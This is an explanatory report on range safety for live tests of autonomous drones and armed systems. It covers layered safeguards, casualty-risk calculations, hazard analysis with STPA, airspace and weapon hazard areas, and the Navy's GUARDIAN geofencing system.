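# Range safety in live tests of autonomous and armed systems

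## What range safety is and how autonomy changes it

Range safety is the set of rules, equipment and people that keep the risk of a test harming anyone or anything within the level a responsible official has accepted. It began with missiles, artillery and target drones. It now also has to cover military aircraft, boats and ground robots that make some of their own decisions.

A test range is an area of land, water and airspace that a government controls so its forces and contractors can test weapons and vehicles. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and the Pacific Missile Range Facility in Hawaii are US examples. A range's airspace over land is usually restricted, so other aircraft may enter it only under certain conditions. Ranges off the US coast have warning areas, which start three nautical miles out and alert pilots to the danger.

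The main American document for experimental drones is the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). US ranges agree on common standards through the council, and its criteria are advisory until a range writes them into its own rules. The criteria are meant to help an official answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?"

That official is the range commander, who decides whether the test may go ahead and accepts the remaining risk. The commander works to numerical limits on expected casualties but may exceed them when the need is great enough, provided a formal waiver records the decision. During the test, a flight safety officer makes the minute-by-minute decisions. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives this officer authority to hold the operation, abort it or end the flight.

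The public has the strongest claim to protection, followed by the crews of other aircraft and ships and the test staff. NASA treats staff differently from the public and lets those with essential or safety-critical jobs stay inside a hazardous zone if they have the right training or an escort. Property is also protected, especially where damage would cause greater harm. The council's examples include fuel farms, power plants and ammunition stores, along with satellite antennas and cultural sites.

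### The runaway over Palmdale

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Grumman F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, as the target for a missile test over the Pacific. The Hellcat was a Second World War fighter that the Navy had converted to fly by radio control. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's blog column *Flightdeck Friday*, which draws on the historian Peter Merlin, controllers found as the aircraft climbed that it no longer responded to radio commands, and it turned left towards Los Angeles instead of continuing over the ocean.

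The Navy asked the Air Force for help, and two F-89D Scorpion interceptors took off from Oxnard, five miles away. Each carried 104 unguided rockets and no cannon. The crews waited for the drone to cross thinly populated country and then tried to fire while turning with it, using an automatic fire-control system, but no rockets launched. The X-Hunters, a group that searches for old aircraft wrecks, attribute this to a design fault. The crews switched to manual firing, but the Air Force had removed the gun sights a month earlier because the automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary. The two jets fired all 208 rockets and missed with every one.

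The rockets then came down and started brush fires. The individual fires in the Naval Institute's account add up to about 600 acres, while the columnist Barney Brantingham gives a total of 1,000. One fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. In Palmdale, fragments went through two homes and tore up the front of a car with a teenager and his mother inside. Nobody was hurt. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel, then crashed in the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport, cutting three power lines on the way down.

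Almost all the damage came from the attempt to stop the drone. The Navy could no longer steer the aircraft and had no way of its own to end the flight, so it had to improvise one over a populated area. The empty ocean gave no protection once the aircraft turned away from it, and only the fuel on board limited how far it could fly.

### What classical range safety assumes

The Hellcat was a simple machine with a broken control link, not an autonomous system in any modern sense, and classical range safety has good methods for handling that problem. Those methods depend on a planned path, known failure modes and a human in control. If analysts know roughly where a vehicle will be at each moment, they can work out where it or its debris would land after a failure and keep people away from those places. The Range Commanders Council expects a range user to provide a mishap history, a hazard analysis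 and a list of the single faults that could cause a disaster. The ground station should have working control of the vehicle throughout the flight, and the range should have a procedure ready in case the station loses it.

A hypothetical jet drone flies at 150 metres per second over a range 40 km wide. From the middle, it can reach the edge in two minutes and 13 seconds. With an hour of fuel, it can cover 540 km, more than 13 times the width of the range. The flight is routine if a pilot is at the controls and the drone follows a planned route down the centre. Analysts draw a corridor around the route, add a margin for wind and debris, and clear it.

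When software chooses the route, the drone no longer keeps to a corridor and could be anywhere on the range at any minute, including near the edge and pointing outwards. The people watching it also lose their main sign of trouble, which is a departure from the planned path. The council's glossary uses this idea in its definition of "undirected flight", one sense of which covers an aircraft that its pilot cannot control and that no longer behaves in a planned or predictable way. An autonomous drone that turns unexpectedly may be working as designed, so the safety officer has to judge the flight by whether it is getting close to a limit.

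Software that chooses the target makes the area harder to clear. A range can put a target in one place and keep people away from the line of fire. If the weapon chooses its own target, the range also has to consider everything the weapon might mistake for one, such as a camera truck, a chase aircraft or a safety boat.

Autonomy also makes failure modes harder to list. Engineers have seen how engines and servos fail and can count the ways, but software can make a wrong decision while every component is working normally, in a situation that nobody thought to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the performance of "black box" components in untested scenarios is unknown, and that small, carefully chosen changes in the input can cause errors in components that learned their behaviour from data. A drone's good safety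 record on last month's software is also weak evidence that this month's version is safe.

In the guidebook's account, the most important factor is the human operator, an independent layer of safety that autonomy removes. Operators spend years learning how to avoid accidents, and without them, designers, developers and testers have to build that knowledge into the machine. A person who only supervises is a weaker safeguard than one who is already flying. If the supervisor of the jet drone needs ten seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and send a command, the drone travels another 1.5 km in that time. Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as the most critical challenge they faced. Part of the difficulty is that tests often have to take place before anyone fully understands the hazards, because one purpose of testing is to find them.

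The 2018 criteria do allow for this kind of risk, which comes from what the testers do not know. They call it "epistemic" risk and require a range to plan for hazards that nobody has identified. The range can prepare contingency plans, change or drop the affected test events, or have the responsible official knowingly accept a particular bad outcome. Each option has drawbacks. Dropping events shrinks the test envelope, which is the set of speeds, heights, distances, targets and behaviours that the test may include, and the first events to be dropped are likely to be those in which the autonomous system has the most freedom.

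Some of the classical method still works because physical limits apply whatever the software does. The jet drone cannot fly farther than its fuel allows or turn more tightly than its wings allow. Range staff can therefore calculate what a vehicle is able to reach even when they cannot predict what it will do, and most safeguards for autonomous systems start from that calculation.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and AI-enabled

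The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically and the vehicles that carry them.

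These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and said that people routinely confuse the existing categories. Other countries need not use these definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

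The directive's definitions are less useful to a range than they seem, because they classify a system by who selects the target and don't address who selects the path. A drone that plans its own route and then attacks a vehicle that an operator marked on a screen is semi-autonomous under the directive, yet it can still fly off the range. An unarmed scout drone that chooses its own route can also fly off the range, but the definitions don't cover it because it is not a weapon system. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems as good practice, which is sensible on a range. A safety officer needs to know separately how much freedom the system has to move and how much it has to fire.

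Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. In the guidebook's terms, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine that can carry it out without outside control. AI, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, is one way to achieve this. Machine learning, in which a program learns from data without explicit instructions, is one branch of AI. A missile that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on chooses its own target but may need little more than a receiver and a list of signals. An image-recognition program that advises an analyst is AI with no autonomy. When the directive came out, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI, although its role was likely to grow (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The difference affects how much testers can know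 in advance, because engineers can read a short list of rules and work out what it will do, which is rarely possible with a large learned model.

Autonomous and armed systems go through two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers check whether a system meets its technical requirements and look for faults while the design can still change. In operational testing, the people who would use the system in the field try it under realistic conditions to see whether it can do its job. Range staff know least about a vehicle during its first live developmental tests. Operational tests involve more vehicles and more people, and testers are keener to let the system behave as it would in war.

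### Layers of protection

No single safeguard is enough for a vehicle whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, so a range uses several, listed below from the outermost to the innermost.

| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty area | Keeps people and valuable property away from the places that the vehicle, weapon or debris could reach | The vehicle staying inside and outsiders staying out |
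| Geofence | Triggers a turn, a landing or a stop when the vehicle nears a software boundary | A correct position and working controls |
| Run-time assurance monitor | Overrides the autonomy when it is about to break a safety limit | Good sensor data, and a limit that somebody thought to write down |
| Human takeover | Lets a safety pilot switch off the autonomy and take control | A working link or a seat aboard, and enough time |
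| Flight termination system | Ends the flight in a controlled way through separate equipment | Its own power, and its own command link or rules |
| Harmless munition | Replaces the live warhead with dead weight or instruments | The crew loading the right round |

The empty area and the harmless munition work without detecting or reacting to anything. The four layers between them have to detect a problem and act in time. If the jet drone is 5 km from the edge of the range and heading straight for it, it will reach the edge in 33 seconds. The geofence should turn it back. If it doesn't, and the safety pilot needs ten seconds to react, the drone is 3.5 km from the edge when the pilot tries the controls. If the controls have no effect and the safety officer takes another ten seconds to order termination, the wreck has to come down within the remaining 2 km.

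The stack's reliability depends on how independent its layers are. Two layers are independent when no single fault, shared part or shared mistaken assumption can disable both. When one cause does disable both, engineers call it a common-mode failure, and the Range Commanders Council wants such failures identified and their probability assessed before a flight. Suppose that a geofence and a monitor each fail in one emergency out of 100. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together in one emergency out of 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about one out of 900, and the second layer adds much less protection.

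This mistake is easy to make with satellite positioning. The jet drone's geofence, its monitor and the map on the safety pilot's screen may all take their position from the same receiver aboard the drone. If that receiver is wrong by 5 km, all three will show the drone inside the range while it flies over a town. A second receiver of the same model may not help, since the same jamming or software bug can affect both. A different kind of measurement, such as the range's own radar, does help, which is why the council's criteria call for tracking that does not depend on the vehicle. NASA's definition of a flight termination system similarly requires it to provide for "independent and deliberate" termination of an errant flight.

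People's decisions can undermine a backup's independence, just as shared hardware can. The F-89 crews at Palmdale nominally had a manual backup, but the Air Force, trusting the automatic system, had removed the sights that would have made it useful. Independence can also be lost when one team writes both the autonomy and the monitor meant to check it, and builds the same misunderstanding into both. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that safety is harder to achieve when developers introduce monitors after initial development instead of designing them in from the start.

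Full independence is sometimes impossible. A small drone may have no room for a second battery, receiver and antenna, and the council acknowledges that new, higher-performance vehicles may exceed a range's capacity to supply an extra layer of safety. The commander then has to make up for the missing protection, usually by clearing a larger area or allowing only a smaller test.

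## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to test

A range commander usually has to decide whether a new vehicle may fly before it has flown much. The 2018 criteria from the Range Commanders Council divide that decision into five parts: how the test team manages risk, how many people the vehicle is likely to hurt, what property it could damage, whether it could hit another aircraft, and whether the safeguards will work. The parts overlap on purpose, because analysts who miss a hazard in one part may notice it in another.

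### The five criteria

Risk management starts with a list of hazards, including those that come from software, operating procedures and training. The test team rates each hazard by how bad the outcome would be and how often it is likely to happen. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2001), a supplement that explains the reasoning behind an earlier edition, gives a scale for these ratings. On this scale, a catastrophic hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, or do more than $1 million of damage, and an improbable one happens less than once in a million flight hours.

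The team then chooses controls, which the supplement ranks. The best option is to remove the hazard by changing the design or the test, followed by safety devices, then warning devices, then procedures and training. Procedures and training should never be the only control on a high-risk hazard, so a briefing that tells the safety pilot to watch for odd behaviour is not enough on its own.

The casualty criterion limits the expected harm to people on the ground, and most of the arithmetic below concerns it. To protect property, range staff identify important sites and choose a route that avoids them, especially during take-off, landing and unusual manoeuvres, or after one half of a duplicated system has failed. If the software chooses the route, staff instead have to make each site a no-go zone and find a way to enforce it.

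The collision criterion depends on who else is in the air. In airspace reserved for the test, the range keeps outsiders away and briefs everyone taking part. In shared military airspace, the team also has to compensate for a drone's weaker ability to see other aircraft and its slower response to air traffic control. Anywhere else, the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve the flight. An autonomous vehicle with no track record should be tested in reserved airspace, where it can't endanger outside aircraft.

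Finally, the team has to show that its safeguards will work if the test cannot meet one of the other criteria without them, as is usually the case for a vehicle that picks its own path. The Range Commanders Council asks for different evidence for each type of safeguard. A range may require termination hardware to meet the council's standard. A software safeguard, such as a routine that flies the drone home when it loses its link, needs a hazard analysis under an approved software safety programme. Any operator procedure that counts as a safeguard must be documented, reviewed and approved.

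### Three routes to approval

A commander can approve the risk to people on the ground by containment, by calculation or by judgement.

Containment is the simplest approach. If the vehicle stays over empty land or water, the public is safe however often it crashes. Range staff have to confirm that the area is empty, by watching it or fencing it, and that the vehicle will stay inside. They look for failures that could carry the vehicle outside the area, check where its lost-link routine would take it, and add an independent termination system if they need one. In the Range Commanders Council's 2001 account, ranges typically use containment for flight tests, for high-risk operations and for vehicles whose chance of failure nobody can predict. All three tend to apply to new autonomy software.

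Where people live under the flight path, analysts can calculate the risk instead. The expected number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, has to be below one per million flight hours. The route should also avoid towns, schools, hospitals and stadiums, because a flight with a low average risk can still include a few minutes of very high risk.

The commander may consider a qualitative argument, based on judgement, when analysts have too little data for a calculation, when the range cannot fully contain the hazard, or when there is a compelling requirement for the test data. The commander has to understand the argument's weaknesses and accept the remaining risk. The Range Commanders Council says that without a compelling requirement, the team "shall" avoid the hazardous test or test point. The council uses "shall" to mark a requirement, which the team can depart from only by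 proving an equal level of safety or getting a waiver.

This rule can remove whole behaviours from a test. Developers of a hypothetical scout drone that follows vehicles might plan three runs. In the first, the drone follows a truck down the middle of the range. In the second, the truck drives towards the boundary. The third repeats the second while a jammer blocks satellite positioning. The range can contain the first run easily and the second with a wide margin. In the third, the geofence may not have the drone's correct position, and nobody has data on what the software will do. If the contract requires the drone to work under jamming, the team has a compelling requirement. If an engineer only wants to know whether the drone would give up the chase or follow the truck off the range, the team probably doesn't have one, so it drops the run from the plan.

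Exploratory tests are the hardest to get approved. A team can defend a dangerous test point by explaining what question the result will settle, but this is difficult when the reason for flying is that nobody knows how the software will behave. Refusing the test is usually right for the people living near the range, but it means the drone could enter service without anyone having seen what it does in the situation the test would have covered.

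### Limits for missiles, rockets and shells

The 2018 criteria leave out vehicles that already have airworthiness certificates, small drones flying under civil rules, and expendable targets. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers guided and unguided rockets, artillery, missile intercepts, space launches and re-entry. Its main limits apply to each mission.

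| Measure, per mission | General public | Mission-essential staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one person becomes a casualty | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Expected casualties among everyone exposed | 100 in a million | 300 in a million |

The public here includes people on the base who are not essential to the mission or to a neighbouring operation. A range needs both limits because a test can meet one and still exceed the other. If the only person near a missile's path is a caretaker with a 50 in a million chance of serious injury, the group total is half the 100 in a million the standard allows, but the caretaker's own risk is 50 times the individual limit of 1 in a million. With a million people nearby, each facing a tiny risk, the individual limit would be easy to meet and the group limit would be the harder one.

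The limits for drones and missiles are not interchangeable, because the drone limit applies to each flight hour and the missile limit to each shot. Drones fly for many more hours, so an hourly limit makes sense for them. A two-hour drone flight at its limit carries two millionths of an expected casualty, while a single missile shot may carry 100 millionths. The council also recommends an annual ceiling of 3,000 millionths for the public, which 30 missile shots at the maximum would reach.

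An armed drone can fall under both documents, one for the aircraft and the other for the rocket it fires. A loitering munition fits neither document well because it circles like a drone and then dives on its target like a missile. The council wrote neither document for ground robots or boats.

### Working out expected casualties

The calculation for a drone multiplies three numbers:

Expected casualties per flight hour = uncontrolled-crash rate × casualty area × population density

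The casualty area is the patch of ground where a crash would seriously hurt anyone standing there. Suppose a drone has one uncontrolled crash every 1,000 hours, its casualty area is 100 square metres, and it flies over land with 50 people per square kilometre. A hundred square metres is 0.0001 of a square kilometre, so a crash seriously hurts 0.005 people on average. At one crash every 1,000 hours, that gives 5 casualties per million hours, which exceeds the limit of 1 per million.

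With a safeguard that fails one time in 100, such as a termination system that brings the drone down on empty ground, only one runaway in 100 still threatens anybody. The risk drops to 0.05 in a million, a twentieth of the limit. The range could also meet the limit without the safeguard by moving the flight to land with fewer than ten people per square kilometre.

The casualty area depends on how the drone comes down. The Range Commanders Council's 2001 method takes the drone's length and wingspan and adds a one-foot border on every side to allow for the size of a person. A drone 7.5 metres long with a 12-metre wingspan that drops straight down covers about 100 square metres. If it glides in, analysts add the distance it travels while descending the last six feet and the distance it slides before stopping. With 20 metres of glide and 60 metres of slide, the same drone covers about 1,100 square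 metres, and the expected casualties rise elevenfold. The full formula has two more terms, for the chance that a hit is fatal and for how many people are under shelter, but cautious analysts set both to one.

The limit comes from piloted flying. Between 1980 and 1998, US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours, a figure that includes the Italian cable car disaster of 1998. An older precedent dates from 1949, when Congress authorised a missile range in Florida and the legislative record included a promise that test flights would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The 2001 supplement counted only deaths. The 2018 criteria kept the same number but also count serious injuries, which makes the limit stricter.

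The formula uses the population density under the planned route, which assumes that the drone's position is unrelated to where people are. This weakness matters more for autonomous vehicles than for others. A drone that searches for vehicles will spend its time over roads and car parks, so the density under its actual path could be well above the average for the area. Analysts may not know by how much until it has flown.

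### Where a crash rate would come from

The crash rate is the hardest number to find. The Range Commanders Council suggested four sources in 2001: the vehicle's own accident record, the record of a similar vehicle, a reliability study, or a worst-case guess. None of them suits new autonomy software very well.

A new vehicle has little flight history, but if it has flown for a while without crashing, those hours can be used to calculate an upper limit on its crash rate. If crashes happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of flying T hours without one is e<sup>−rate × T</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/T crashes per hour, with 95% confidence. Thirty hours without a crash give a limit of 0.1 per hour, and 300 hours give 0.01. To support the rate of 0.001 in the worked example, the drone would need about 3,000 hours without a crash, which would take nearly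 six years at ten flight hours a week.

The table below repeats the sum for the same drone and the same land.

| Evidence | Crash rate per hour | Expected casualties per million hours, no safeguard | With a safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: assume one crash every hour | 1 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 30 hours without a crash | 0.1 | 500 | 5 |
| 300 hours without a crash | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
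| 3,000 hours without a crash | 0.001 | 5 | 0.05 |

The drone fails on every row without a safeguard and would need more than 15,000 clean hours to pass, but with a safeguard it passes after a few hundred. The approval therefore depends on the safeguard's one-in-100 figure, and the range needs good evidence both for that figure and for the assumption that whatever sends the drone astray does not also disable the safeguard.

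The ceiling also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, which the council warned might not be true in a vehicle's first test flights. Software updates violate that assumption, although flight hours logged before an update may still count as evidence about the engine and the airframe. The same problem arises when testers rely on another vehicle's accident record. In the council's example, the Pioneer drone's record might be valid for a Pioneer variant but not for a new drone that takes off vertically. Two drones with identical airframes but different autonomy software could differ even more than the Pioneer and the vertical-takeoff drone.

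Reliability studies base their estimates on the ways parts can fail, so they are little help in assessing software that works as written but still makes a bad choice. Analysts are left to assume the worst case. If they assume one crash every flight hour, the drone has to fly over land with fewer than one person per 100 square kilometres, which is close to containment.

In the practice engineers call "fly-fix-fly", a team flies a vehicle until something goes wrong, fixes it and flies again. This eventually produced crash rates, but each fix to autonomy software creates a partly new system, and the team finds each fault when it happens in the air. Developers and testers therefore need a way to look for dangerous behaviour before the first flight.

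### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the test-planning methods in the Department of Defense guidebook, does not require a crash rate. Analysts using it treat an accident as a loss of control and not just as a broken part, so they can find cases in which every component works but the combination is still dangerous.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A pilot flies the lead aircraft, and a neural network flies a second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The network is a program that learned to fly in simulation, by trial and error. A run-time assurance monitor corrects any command that would take the wingman too close to the lead aircraft or across a geofence. A safety pilot aboard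 the wingman can take over.

The analysts first listed five losses they wanted to prevent: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the test's goals. A failed test counts as a loss because the crew would have to fly it again and take the same risks twice. They then named six hazards that could lead to these losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and turned each one into a constraint. For example, the hazard "Aircraft exits allowable airspace" became a rule that the aircraft shall not leave that airspace.

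Next they drew the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what sends each command, what receives it, and what information comes back. Inside the wingman, the neural network sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the monitor. The monitor passes on those commands, or corrected ones, to the control selector, a switch that determines whose commands reach the aircraft. The safety pilot has a separate path to the same switch. A second monitor checks limits such as airspeed and angle of attack and can hand control to the pilot. The aircraft reports its position and motion to all of them.

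For each arrow on the diagram, the analysts asked how the signal could cause harm. A command can be unsafe if it is sent when it should not be, not sent when it is needed, sent too early or too late, or kept up for too long or too short a time. STPA calls each such case an unsafe control action. The analysts worked out how each could happen and wrote a requirement to prevent it.

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Resulting requirement |
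|---|---|---|
| The monitor sends a dangerous speed command | It works in feet per second and the switch expects knots | Both use the same units and format |
| The monitor sends its correction too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The monitor finishes within part of the slot |
| The monitor sends no correction | An engineer turns it off, then on again when the aircraft has already broken a limit | The controls check for this and warn the crew first |
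| The safety pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the leader for too long | The pilot ends the test |

A crash rate calculated from component failures would miss errors like the mix-up over units. A command of 400 feet per second is about 237 knots. If the switch reads it as 400 knots, it tells the aircraft to fly nearly 70% faster than the monitor specified, even though no component has failed.

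The analysis also changed the design. Hobbs and colleagues found that the diagram needed extra signals between the crew, the network and the monitors. They also added a check that the wingman starts each run far enough from the geofence for the monitor to stop it in time. The team did the analysis before anyone built the system because such changes are easier to make on a diagram than in a finished aircraft.

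The study is less reassuring for a drone with nobody aboard. If a sensor on the wingman reports a false position, the network and both monitors act on it, and the analysts rely on the safety pilot to check the instruments and look out of the window. They also rely on the pilot to deal with the leader's jet wash and several other dangers that the monitor doesn't cover. An uncrewed test would need a substitute for the pilot in each case, such as the range's own radar. Under many of the other requirements, the crew must follow a contingency plan that has not yet been written.

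STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can show a commander that the team has considered a wrong unit or a late correction, but it can't estimate the crash rate. Its results depend on what the analysts imagine, and because Have Leash was hypothetical, there are no flight results to show what they missed. The analysts also assumed that the pilots or ground crew would notice any condition the team hadn't planned for.

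### Accepting the risk that is left

A safety team will not identify every hazard before a test. For the hazards it misses, called epistemic hazards, the Range Commanders Council tells ranges to work backwards from the outcome. For example, the team may not be able to predict why a drone would head for a town, but it can still list the drone reaching the town as a disastrous outcome. The team then marks the listed outcomes that have no adequate barrier or contingency plan. Each of these needs more protection, a change to the test or the commander's explicit acceptance.

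A low calculated risk is not enough to show that a system is safe to test. For rocket launches, the Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the uncertainty around a risk estimate can span several orders of magnitude. A test range may skip the detailed uncertainty analysis only if the estimate is below a third of the limit for the group of people exposed. Even then, the council recommends measures such as clearing people away or fitting a flight safety system, because they still help if analysts have underestimated a probability or modelled a failure badly. This advice seems at least as sound for new autonomy software, which has a much shorter track record than rockets.

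The commander should see the remaining risks, the main assumptions, the size of the uncertainties, and what would happen if the termination system failed. The Range Commanders Council's 2001 glossary defines "gambling" as accepting risk without a reasonable assessment. Riskier operations generally need approval from someone more senior. Before waiving a limit, the commander has to understand both the extra risk and the benefit, and the waiver should preferably be recorded before the mission.

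The 2001 supplement lists alternatives to a waiver for a flight whose casualty risk is too high. The range can choose a route over fewer people, evacuate the area, fly at a different time of day, fit a parachute or a termination system, or cancel. The council generally prefers to contain the hazard where possible, which is typically cheaper and requires less data than a risk assessment.

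## Choosing and clearing the airspace and ground

A range that relies on containment has to clear both the air and the surface beneath it. Airspace rules apply only to aircraft, but a falling drone or stray missile also endangers people on the ground and at sea.

### What each kind of airspace keeps out

A pilot needs permission from the agency that uses or controls an American restricted area to enter it while it is active. The restriction covers only the published heights and hours, so ordinary traffic may fly over the area, or through it when it is inactive.

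A warning area offers less protection. Much of it usually lies over international waters, where the United States cannot bar foreign aircraft, so pilots decide whether to enter. British danger areas are also mainly warnings, although byelaws prohibit entry to some during firing.

These designations don't clear the surface, since people there, such as fishing boat captains, have no reason to check aviation charts. Range staff must clear it separately, using fences, roadblocks and patrols on land, and radio warnings and patrol boats at sea. The Range Commanders Council expects a range to have a plan for watching both the surface and the air.

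The cleared ground is often much smaller than the airspace. *Michigan facility designated as DOW national test site for drones* (Kroll, 2026) reports that Michigan's National All-Domain Warfighting Center has more than 17,000 square miles of military airspace (about 44,000 square kilometres), but its main ground site, Camp Grayling, covers nearly 200,000 acres (about 810 square kilometres). If a drone might crash anywhere in that airspace, it is contained only if there are no people on the ground below.

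The UK government's *RA 2320* sets rules for higher-risk, remotely piloted military aircraft. If one of these flies beyond its pilot's sight without an approved system for detecting and avoiding other traffic, it normally needs segregated airspace, which has defined boundaries, heights and hours. Operators set this up even inside an existing danger area, because other military aircraft may be flying there. They also need surveillance that can detect intruders, a way for the people monitoring it to contact the pilot, and the drone's precise position at all times.

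The British alternative is to fly in controlled airspace with the informed consent of the air traffic service. The controllers must fully understand how the aircraft behaves, including after it loses its link. Developers will struggle to meet this requirement if they cannot predict what new autonomy software will do.

### Exclusive and shared use

Exclusive use reserves a block of airspace for one test event. Controllers keep other aircraft out by watching the airspace and talking to nearby traffic. Where their coverage is poor, they have to rely on scheduling and local procedures.

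The range also plans for these arrangements to fail. An outsider may enter the block, or the drone may lose its control link. The operator, the controllers or both may lose track of the drone's position. The Range Commanders Council wants separate plans for a drone flying undirected inside the block and for one leaving it, because a drone that leaves soon endangers aircraft whose pilots don't know about the test.

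With shared use, aircraft not involved in the test may fly in the same restricted or warning area. To make up for the drone's poor view of other traffic, the team can paint the drone a bright colour, fit it with lights, follow it with a chase aircraft, or use radar and ground observers. The team then needs backup plans in case the chase crew loses sight of the drone or the radar loses its position.

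The drone's slower response to controllers matters too. Suppose the hypothetical jet drone from earlier, flying at 150 metres per second, meets a light aircraft coming the other way at 60. If a controller needs 20 seconds to spot the conflict, call the drone's operator and get a turn started, the gap between the two aircraft shrinks by 4.2 km.

Exclusive use avoids most of this risk but takes up range time. In 2022, only one uncrewed vehicle at a time could fly over the Navy's Atlantic Test Ranges at Patuxent River, Maryland, according to Naval Today's *US Navy tests new avoidance tech for manned/unmanned ops*. Six squadrons there test every aircraft for the Navy and Marine Corps. If each drone test takes two hours, five fit in a ten-hour day. Splitting the airspace into two blocks allows ten, but each drone has half the space and reaches an edge sooner.

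Exclusive and shared airspace each limit a test's realism. A drone alone in its block never meets unexpected traffic, so the test cannot show how its software would react. Sharing the airspace brings the traffic back, but the safety precautions change the test conditions. A chase aircraft may appear in the drone's cameras and influence its decisions, and confining the drone to its own layer of altitude removes a choice it would have in war. Once a team has seen how new software manoeuvres alone, it can add other aircraft with briefed crews.

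### Drawing a weapon's hazard area

An armed test also needs an area for the weapon. The US Army's range safety pamphlet, DA PAM 385-63, sets out a method for drawing this area, called a surface danger zone, for guns, rockets and missiles. Range staff begin with a line from the firing point to the target. They extend it to the greatest distance the projectile could travel, which is often far beyond the target, and widen it on both sides to allow for scatter and ricochets. They then add a strip along each side, called Area A, and another across the far end, called Area B, to contain fragments from a warhead that bursts at the edge.

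A guided weapon can stray further sideways than a bullet. A control fin can jam at full deflection and make the missile curve away from its aim line, or the seeker can lock on to the wrong object. Analysts have to work out how far the missile could travel in each direction before it hits the ground or runs out of energy.

In this method, the aim line depends most on a known target. If the weapon chooses its own target, staff don't know where the line will point, so they have to combine the zones for every possible line. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical missile that can travel 8 km and may stray 10 degrees to either side of its aim.

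| Test | Directions to clear | Area to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launcher, one fixed target | 20 degrees | 11 km² |
| Fixed launcher, any target within 45 degrees of straight ahead | 110 degrees | 61 km² |
| Fixed launcher, any target in any direction | Full circle | 201 km² |
| Launch from anywhere in a box 4 km square, any target | Full circle around every point in the box | 345 km² |

The missile is the same in every row, but giving it and its launch vehicle full freedom multiplies the area by about 31. The area in the last row would cover more than 40% of Camp Grayling. If fragments can fly 400 metres, the circle in the third row grows by 21 km².

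A range can shrink the area by fixing the launch point or by blocking shots outside a permitted sector, provided it has good evidence that the block works. Blocking shots also limits what the test can show. If a weapon may fire only forwards, the team can learn whether it picks the right target from those in front of it, but not whether it would have turned round and attacked a truck behind it.

A drone that is itself the weapon can fly as far as its battery or fuel allows. A small drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 15 minutes can travel 18 km, and a circle of that radius covers about 1,020 km². Camp Grayling, which NGAUS's *Guard Post Named National Drone Test Site* describes as the National Guard's largest training facility, is smaller than that. Most ranges cannot clear the whole area such a drone could reach, so they rely on geofences and termination systems to justify clearing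 a smaller one.

### Crossing between two restricted areas

Many ranges consist of several restricted areas with ordinary airspace between them. A drone that takes off in one area and is tested in another has to cross that airspace, where airliners and private aircraft may fly and people may live below.

For the gap, the Range Commanders Council's criteria call for a Certificate of Authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the team has to keep the drone on an agreed route where controllers can follow its position. If the drone loses its link, its automatic routine has to keep it on that route without increasing the danger to other aircraft or people below. A routine that flies straight home could fail this condition, even if it is safe inside the range.

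The Atlantic Test Ranges wanted to move drones safely through a defined corridor between two restricted areas. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes GUARDIAN, the system engineers developed to do this. They took the geofence and no-fly-zone function from TACE, a monitor for autonomous aircraft, and put it in a display on the ground. The operator could see whether the drone was about to cross a boundary, and the drone didn't need another processor aboard. The Navy tried GUARDIAN with launches from Webster Field, an outlying site of the Patuxent River base.

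Lutz and colleagues, some of whom worked on TACE, write that the software "performed admirably". They don't report the number of crossings or how close the drone came to the edge, so the trial is weak evidence of how reliably GUARDIAN would keep a drone in its corridor.

The Navy later also used the system to track other aircraft. NAVAIR's *Manned/Unmanned teaming made safer with Naval Aviation's new avoidance tech* (2022) describes a test with an RQ-21 Blackjack drone as the first flight test, although the launches from Webster Field came four years earlier. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Navy certified GUARDIAN in 2023 and that the aviation authority was evaluating it as another way to meet the rule that pilots see and avoid other aircraft. GUARDIAN entered use at a Marine Corps air station in North Carolina in August 2024. According to Inside Unmanned Systems'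 *Navy's Guardian Unmanned Detect and Avoid Tech Launches Operations*, it tracks aircraft within 200 nautical miles and suggests a turn, climb or descent when a collision is imminent.

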